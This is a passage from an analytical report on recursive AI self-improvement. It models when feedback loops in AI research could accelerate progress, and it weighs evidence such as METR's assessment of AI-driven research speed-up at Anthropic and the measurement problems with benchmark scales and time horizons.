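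This calculation is optimistic about AI because it assumes that AI can take over any task that human researchers do. If AI cannot do some essential task, the humans who do it limit how much the extra AI labour can achieve.

### An explosion of efficiency is not yet one of intelligence

When A grows a thousandfold in this model, the company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no more capable than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was a better use of their time.

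The lower bound depends on L = C·A, which requires AI to become cheaper to run, but researchers often measure efficiency by the cost of training. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between its release year and 2026. A method that makes a model cheaper to train doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to run. If it doesn't, the company saves money on its next model but gets no more AI researchers from its present one.

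A model of an intelligence explosion would also need a quantity to replace A. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires anyone predicting such an explosion to first name this quantity, then claim that its growth will accelerate and cause a break in human history. But researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. They usually measure what share of a set of tasks a system can complete, and a higher score is weak evidence of how much better the system would be at designing its successor.

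In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more efficient algorithms raise AI's general capability, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. They measure each step by its elasticity and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

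Existing algorithms also affect how easy it is to find new ones, even if AI does none of the research. In Jones's equation, this effect has an elasticity of 1 − β. The growth exponent is the sum of the two:

p = (1 − β) + 0.4

With these figures, p exceeds 1 only if β is below 0.4. The simpler model of AI labour is the special case in which the loop contributes λ.

The step from capability to research is a measurable form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands the returns to intelligence well, but point out that a company might measure this elasticity without a theory of intelligence. The elasticity could also change as AI improves, so an exponent above 1 today doesn't guarantee future acceleration. For example, a system might be of little use to researchers until it can judge which experiments are worth running, and then suddenly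 become very useful.

AI could also get better at AI research at an accelerating rate without doing so at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Checking whether a program runs faster is much easier than checking whether a business plan is good, so AI might get better at tasks like speeding up programs much sooner than at tasks like planning a business.

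Suppose the exponent for efficiency is 1.1, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes broad capability 0.2 per cent less responsive to further gains. The exponent for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9. Algorithms would improve at a rising rate while AI's usefulness to hospitals and builders grew more and more slowly.

### Loops through chips and money

AI can increase the computing power available to AI companies. It can help engineers design better chips and improve the factories that make them, and it can earn money to buy more chips. The companies can then train better models and run more of them.

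Past research on chips has been very productive. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled about 20 times while investment doubled 4.2 times, which would put r for chips at nearly 5. Investment is only a rough measure of research effort, and the easiest gains may be gone, but r could fall a long way and still be above 1.

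This loop is limited by how long each cycle takes. Better software can run on existing chips, but a better chip design is useless until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. According to 80,000 Hours, people who put most weight on algorithms expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who put most weight on chips and robots expect an acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

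The loop through revenue can work inside a single company, long before AI has a visible effect on the whole economy. More capable AI earns more, the company spends the money on chips, and the chips make its next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could in principle sustain acceleration even without better algorithms. Suppose 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 1.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent. If the stock of chips grows in proportion to the money invested, the loop has a strength of 0.75. That is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, but it could be enough in combination with another loop that is also too weak alone.

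80,000 Hours sees signs that this loop is already running. It estimates that leading AI companies' computing power has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue 4 to 5 times. These figures are consistent with the loop but are weak evidence for it, because revenue also grows when software improves or when customers learn to use existing products. Companies also buy chips with investors' money, so the growth in chips doesn't show that AI is paying for its own expansion.

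### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Software, hardware and the wider economy affect one another, so testing each separately can give the wrong answer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for a whole network of research sectors.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware raises its own yearly gain by 0.6 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. If hardware stays fixed, software grows with p = 0.6, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of hardware if software stays fixed.

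If both technologies improve by 1 per cent, however, each one's yearly gain rises by 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1 per cent. The gains grow faster than the technologies, so both growth rates rise. The table shows how long successive doublings take if growth starts at 10 per cent a year.

| | 1st doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves and hardware is fixed | 8.0 years | 13.9 years | 24.2 years |
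| Both improve | 6.7 years | 5.8 years | 5.1 years |

The help has to go in both directions. Suppose software's effect on hardware is 0.9 but hardware's effect on software is only 0.1. The two effects still add up to 1, but the combined exponent is now 0.6 + √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.9, and growth slows. If hardware has no effect on software, the exponent is 0.6, however much software helps hardware. The combined exponent is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, the factor by which the effects together multiply a balanced improvement.

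We can't tell from the exponent how long the acceleration takes to appear. If software improves every few weeks and hardware every few years, then over a few months hardware hardly changes and only software's exponent of 0.6 matters. A reactor that needs its delayed neutrons to keep the reaction growing is similar. In both cases the fast loop would die out alone, so the system can speed up only at the pace of the slow one. If software's own exponent passed 1, as in a software intelligence explosion, progress could accelerate without waiting for new hardware.

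Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. The 5 per cent is surprisingly small, which suggests that a little help from AI elsewhere could matter a great deal once software research is fully automated. The six-year figure is less informative, because chip factories take time to build, and a minimum time for each round rules out an actual infinity. At most, it marks when something outside the model must have taken over. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

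### What happens when laboratories share their improvements

The same arithmetic applies to laboratories that learn from one another. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the extra difficulty the gain creates. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the model of AI labour on fixed chips, the boost is λ and the extra difficulty is β, so the reproduction number is r.

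Burtsev also allows for improvements that never reach the next model. An AI system may propose a better training method that fails its tests, or that nobody has time to build in. If r is 1.5 but only 60 per cent of the potential boost is realised, the reproduction number is 0.9. Extra chips or money, by contrast, need not change the reproduction number. In the example with λ = 0.6, a single tenfold increase in chips would make progress four times as fast, but at r = 0.75 progress would still slow down afterwards.

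Burtsev proves in general that a whole field can amplify its own improvements even when no single laboratory does, as the earlier example of ten laboratories suggested. Whether it does depends on how much the laboratories share. If each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two, the group's number is 1.1. If they kept most of their work secret, so that each gained only 0.05 from each of the others, the group's number would be 0.7.

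In Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share freely, each below the threshold on its own, take 2.8 years to get from a level representing human-like general ability to one representing much greater ability. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort and one of them starts exactly at the threshold. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much laboratories really gain from one another. The gain might be small if they tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, because a shared result then saves the others only a few months.

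A company trying to detect self-sustaining acceleration could therefore measure its own loop accurately, find it below 1, and still belong to a field whose loop is above 1. Restricting publication could also weaken the field's loop without slowing any laboratory's own work, though it might leave one laboratory further ahead of the rest.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often just mean different things by it. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed how people use the term. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI progress. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for AI that improves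 with full autonomy.

The table applies these definitions to three cases of the model above, with the numbers of humans and chips fixed.

| | Any feedback | Super-exponential growth | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies 10 per cent of research labour, r = 1.5 | Yes | No | No |
| AI supplies 80 per cent of research labour, r = 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI supplies all research labour, r = 0.75 | Yes | No | Yes |

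This report follows Ord in using "recursive self-improvement" in its broadest sense, which covers any contribution by AI to making more capable AI, however small. By that definition, recursive self-improvement can be important without sustaining itself. In one of Burtsev's illustrative runs, the feedback stays below the threshold throughout, yet AI reaches the higher of his two levels after 74 years instead of 96.

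Researchers in a stricter tradition look for systems that improve their own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues describe three levels proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A program at the lowest level changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, it gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the highest level, it also improves the method. Zhang and colleagues place almost all current systems at the middle level and think no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest.

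That judgement concerns programs that modify themselves. It doesn't cover whether an AI company as a whole, including its staff, chips and models, is getting better at making improvements. Burtsev treats the whole research process as the system, and a process can have a reproduction number above 1 even if people still check every change.

"Intelligence explosion" is ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, while Chalmers, in his reply to his commentators, uses it for a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. If AI rose from the human level to far above it within a year and then levelled off, that would be an intelligence explosion only by Chalmers's definition.

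## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From August to October 2026, it let outside researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff. Their report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

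People who say AI speeds up AI research may mean that AI does a larger share of the work, that researchers get results faster, or that new models improve faster. These can happen separately. AI that is no better or cheaper than the people it replaces can do all the work without changing the pace of research. Models can also improve faster for reasons other than AI's help, such as a bigger budget.

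### How fast are the models improving?

The main evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish is the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, created by the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one number. METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

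According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), estimates ranged from 1.1-fold, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9-fold, depending on the method of calculation. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence that Anthropic kept confidential. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

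Even a modest acceleration was more than many specialists had expected. METR explains that a large acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some input, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

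Much of the acceleration shows up only in models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for an earlier release, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included data from the unreleased models.

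Mowshowitz notes that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old trend. Epoch's public index, which covers all companies, has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, but there are so few of them that the two are hard to tell apart.

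Comparing Anthropic with its competitors suggests another reason for caution. If it had started level with them and then moved at twice their pace for a year, it would now be about a year ahead. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Either the others have accelerated too, or Anthropic's earlier pace was low. For example, if the industry's best score rose by 14 points a year, a company that went from gaining 8 points a year to 15 would nearly double its pace but barely exceed the industry's.

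METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the early growth rate was unusually low. The index also concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may improve more on those than on vaguer work. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

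Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

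METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own claim because METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but nobody else can reproduce it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports that AI companies have given METR free access to their models.

The trend will also be harder to interpret from now on. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend). If its models' scores rise more slowly in early 2027, that won't show that AI has become less useful to the company's researchers.

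### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic used more compute each year, but that growth had not sped up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

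Reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is a more serious rival explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that progress had sped up temporarily and would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute. A company can make fast gains while it expands a small programme tenfold, but it can't keep expanding the programme at that rate once it uses much of the budget. Anthropic's models were still improving quickly in October 2026, which counts somewhat against this explanation. To test it properly, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divided its compute.

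METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share seems to have grown since then.

If the 80 per cent figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, and the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, then without AI it would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.2 if the overall pace has risen to 1.3, and 2.1 if it has risen to 3. So AI's contribution is probably substantial, but METR's central estimates do not imply that AI alone has doubled the pace.

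### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The distinction matters because Anthropic has promised stronger precautions once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's test for this. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

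In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" when it measured its own progress. It also said the model was still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

METR published its estimate only six weeks later, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR had data on newer models, and a pace that has only recently doubled may not yet count as sustained. "AI-attributable" is also ambiguous. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 and other causes bring the total to 2, AI has not doubled the pace by itself, but someone could still plausibly attribute most of the doubling to AI.

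Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic wrote in the papers it filed for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

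McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its shared programs, up from a few per cent at most before February 2025. Freedom Bunker repeats the 80 per cent figure in its account of Amodei's November essay.

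The share of code written by AI is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day, as it did before using Claude, and Claude writes another 400. Claude's share is 80 per cent and the team produces five times as much code, but whether it achieves five times as much depends on what the extra code is for. Counting lines also leaves out the work of deciding what to build and checking the result.

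Another measure is meant to show who directs the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise this work. The company used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so errors in their judgement could affect the whole series.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. He was projecting far ahead from about six months of growth, and the tasks Claude took over first were presumably the easiest to hand over. In METR's interviews, staff said AI mainly sped up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. EconoTimes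 reports that AI had yet to carry out any major, high-impact task in model training by itself. Claude could therefore do a quarter of the work while contributing much less than a quarter of the progress.

For OpenAI, the best public figure is how much its researchers spend on coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs), which is a rough measure of the inference compute they use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart that OpenAI published in September 2026. The median researcher's daily spending rose from close to zero in February to about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August.

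Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may reflect a higher price for the same amount of work. Even without a price change, the chart measures only spending on research, not results. Researchers presumably spend the money because they find the agents useful, but someone who runs ten agents on a problem and discards nine of the answers spends ten times as much as they would on one agent, without getting ten times the result.

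All these figures come from companies that sell AI and have an interest in showing how much it can do. They are still good evidence that AI now does a lot of work inside both companies, because the figures changed too much within a few months for modest errors to explain.

### How much faster do researchers get results?

Anthropic's employees believe AI makes them much faster. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published earlier in 2026, gave an average self-reported gain of about fourfold. By October, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

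People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work need checking, because even skilled people can be wrong about whether it has made them faster or slower. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps now.

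In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also gave little weight to the October figures, because they came from informal polls on the company's messaging system and people had answered without much thought.

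Even accurate answers would not measure the company's overall pace. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week writing code and half on discussions and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, the week's work takes 54 per cent of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A 12-fold speed-up on some tasks is therefore compatible with METR's estimate that the whole company has roughly doubled its pace.

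People may also use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. A researcher who once drew one graph to check a result may now ask for twelve. Productivity, measured by the number of graphs, has risen twelvefold, but the eleven extra graphs are probably worth less than the first, or the researcher would have drawn them before.

Another way to measure AI's ability is to give it a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

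Two case studies are too few to establish a success rate, and both models are older than the ones METR found inside Anthropic. The result still fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. AI can do much of the work while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. This can speed up the company considerably, because its researchers can test more of their ideas.

### Can the choice of scale create an acceleration?

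Saying that models are improving "twice as fast" only makes sense on a scale where equal steps mean equal progress, and nobody has such a scale for intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they could still disagree about what numbers to give them.

Chess shows how much the numbers matter. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points as that opponent. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 100 Elo points a year.

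| Years | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but its rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially, and its share of points won levels off. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and either measure is reasonable to use.

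A test with a maximum score can make progress look slower than it is. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI research had run into diminishing returns. His evidence was that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

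But an exam score can't exceed 100 per cent, so high scores leave less room for gains in points. Suppose one model raises the best score from 50 to 66.1 per cent and a later one raises it from 90 to 93.6. The first removes 32 per cent of the remaining errors and the second removes 36 per cent, so the second is the bigger improvement by that measure, although it adds fewer points. The first is bigger when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which it multiplies by 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the second. The rise in spending may well mean that progress takes more effort, but the shrinking gains in points are poor evidence of that.

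Epoch builds its index much like an Elo rating, with tests in place of opponents. Scores can therefore keep rising after models max out any single test, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones. But a point at the top of the index may not represent as much progress as a point lower down, and METR's figure of 1.9 depends on treating them as equal.

Suppose a company's index rises over three years from 100 to 110, then 120, then 139. The last gain is 1.9 times the one before. Now suppose that what we care about, such as the economic value of the models, doubles with every 10 points. It goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to about 15, so the last gain is about 5.5 times the one before. On this scale, progress was already exponential before the index began to rise faster. If high points on the index counted for less than low ones, the last gain would be less than 1.9 times the one before, and the acceleration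 might disappear.

We can't calculate which of these scales is right, because the choice depends on the question. A scale based on economic value might suit someone asking how soon AI will affect jobs, but finding out whether AI research feeds on itself requires a scale that reflects how useful a model is to researchers. We can't assume that a growth exponent estimated on one scale applies to another, so test scores are an uncertain guide to the strength of the feedback loop.

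### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model with a time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

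A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as for older models. Observers could therefore report a new record based on the 50 per cent figure or hardly any progress based on the 80 per cent figure.

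Measurements of long time horizons are also imprecise, because few tests contain tasks that take a person a day or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January revision raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Even the revised tests can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, was already at least that long. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up later in the year, when the test scores suggest that Anthropic was moving fastest.

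Time horizons could become infinite without AI's intelligence becoming unlimited. Ord compares them to the average time between failures, a measure of reliability that becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate while it works, its chance of finishing a task without one shrinks exponentially with the task's length.

| Fatal mistakes per 100 hours of work | 50 per cent time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
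|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 hours | 90.5% |
| 5 | 14 hours | 95.1% |
| 1 | 69 hours | 99.0% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

The time horizon grows tenfold between the first row and the third, then becomes infinite. Success on one-hour tasks rises by less than ten percentage points over the whole table. (Real models are less regular than this. A model with a constant rate of mistakes would have an 80 per cent horizon about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon, whereas for Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth as long.)

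A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR uses, however long they were. Those tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The model might still be unable to learn continuously from experience, need far more examples than a person to pick up a new skill, or lack the creativity to find a good research question. Another system could also be much better at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with less compute.

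Ord suggests the same could happen with computing efficiency. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited compute, a system might stop improving at tasks without such a check, such as judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

A time horizon also measures how long a task AI can handle, not how quickly it works, so Ord doubts that an infinite time horizon would shorten each round of self-improvement much. A model that never made a mistake might still need three months to train its successor.

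## Is the AI feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI did all the research on its own software and the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would accelerate only if the returns to research, r, were above 1. Most central estimates of r for software are between 0.8 and 2, with margins of error that include 1. But AI doesn't do all the research yet, so two studies from the autumn of 2026 estimated the loop's strength from recent progress. One finds that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed to sustain itself. The other puts its eventual strength too close to that threshold for the data to show which side it is on.

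### What earlier software shows

When efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially for years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the American economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess program Stockfish because its development is closer to AI research and well recorded. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so the number of tests per day measures research effort. Erdil and colleagues measured efficiency by converting each gain in chess rating into the computation it saves. A gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computation.

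From 255 such measurements, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12. If AI took over this research, the growth exponent, p, would be about 0.92, and progress would slow gradually. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate would still be 56 per cent of its starting value.

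Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain summary of the same work, gives median estimates above 1 for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, programs that solve logic problems, and linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints). But each estimate relies on a single data point, the average growth rate over several years, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. The computer vision figure also measures how efficiently a system can be trained, not how efficiently it runs. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result more weight.

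A year later, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident, arguing in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden published further estimates that year, as did Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists them together.

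| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The table contains fewer independent results than rows, because both of Davidson's 2025 analyses draw heavily on the 2024 work.

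### What counts as research effort?

These ranges understate the uncertainty, because r depends on what an analyst counts as research effort. The table combines a common estimate, that the efficiency of language models triples every year, with three growth rates for research effort that Tadepalli reports.

| Research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.2-fold | 5.3 |
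| Staff at the leading laboratories | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |
| Staff and experimental compute at the laboratories | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |

The same progress can therefore put r far above the threshold or slightly below it, depending on the measure used. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a lower base. Ideally, an analyst would choose the measure that best explains the ups and downs in progress, but often no measure explains them better than a steady trend does.

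That problem affects even long series. In the American data, research effort and productivity rose so nearly in step that 67 years of figures carry about as much information about λ and β separately as three unrelated observations would. Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence in those data that research effort had affected productivity at all. In the chess data, by contrast, the number of tests varied independently enough for its effect to show.

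### Does a better model help enough?

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if research labour grows in proportion to efficiency, as it would if AI did all the work. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and calculate the strength of the loop from three numbers:

(returns to research) × (growth in research effort per unit of capability) × (growth in capability per unit of efficiency)

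Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. Like Burtsev's reproduction number, the product compares how much each improvement boosts research with how much harder the next one is.

They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they use Epoch's index of capabilities, which rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute across past models. That corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They assume doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since a model trained twice as efficiently is like one trained with twice the compute.

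They have almost no direct evidence for the second number, how much each extra point raises research effort, so they work out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose that efficiency doubles and the next model scores 4.5 points higher. With returns of 1, research effort must also double, or the next doubling will take longer than the last. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

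For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. A doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by 48 per cent, when 100 per cent is needed to keep up the pace.

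### How much could the calculation be off?

Staff reported the fourfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so total research effort must have risen less. The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points from Opus 4.8, so the two figures don't quite match. Correcting the first two problems would lower the estimate of the loop's strength below 0.56.

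Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect if AI has become useful only recently. If all of the gain had come from the last 8 points, each of those would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October was double their estimate of a few months before. If their models gained less than 4.5 points in between, that rise would also be above the threshold, though a doubling in people's estimates of their own productivity isn't the same as a doubling of research effort.

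The returns to research are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for all the methods that go into a finished model. The next table shows their calculation repeated with three of these estimates and everything else unchanged.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Returns to research | Gain needed per point | Strength of the loop |
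|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

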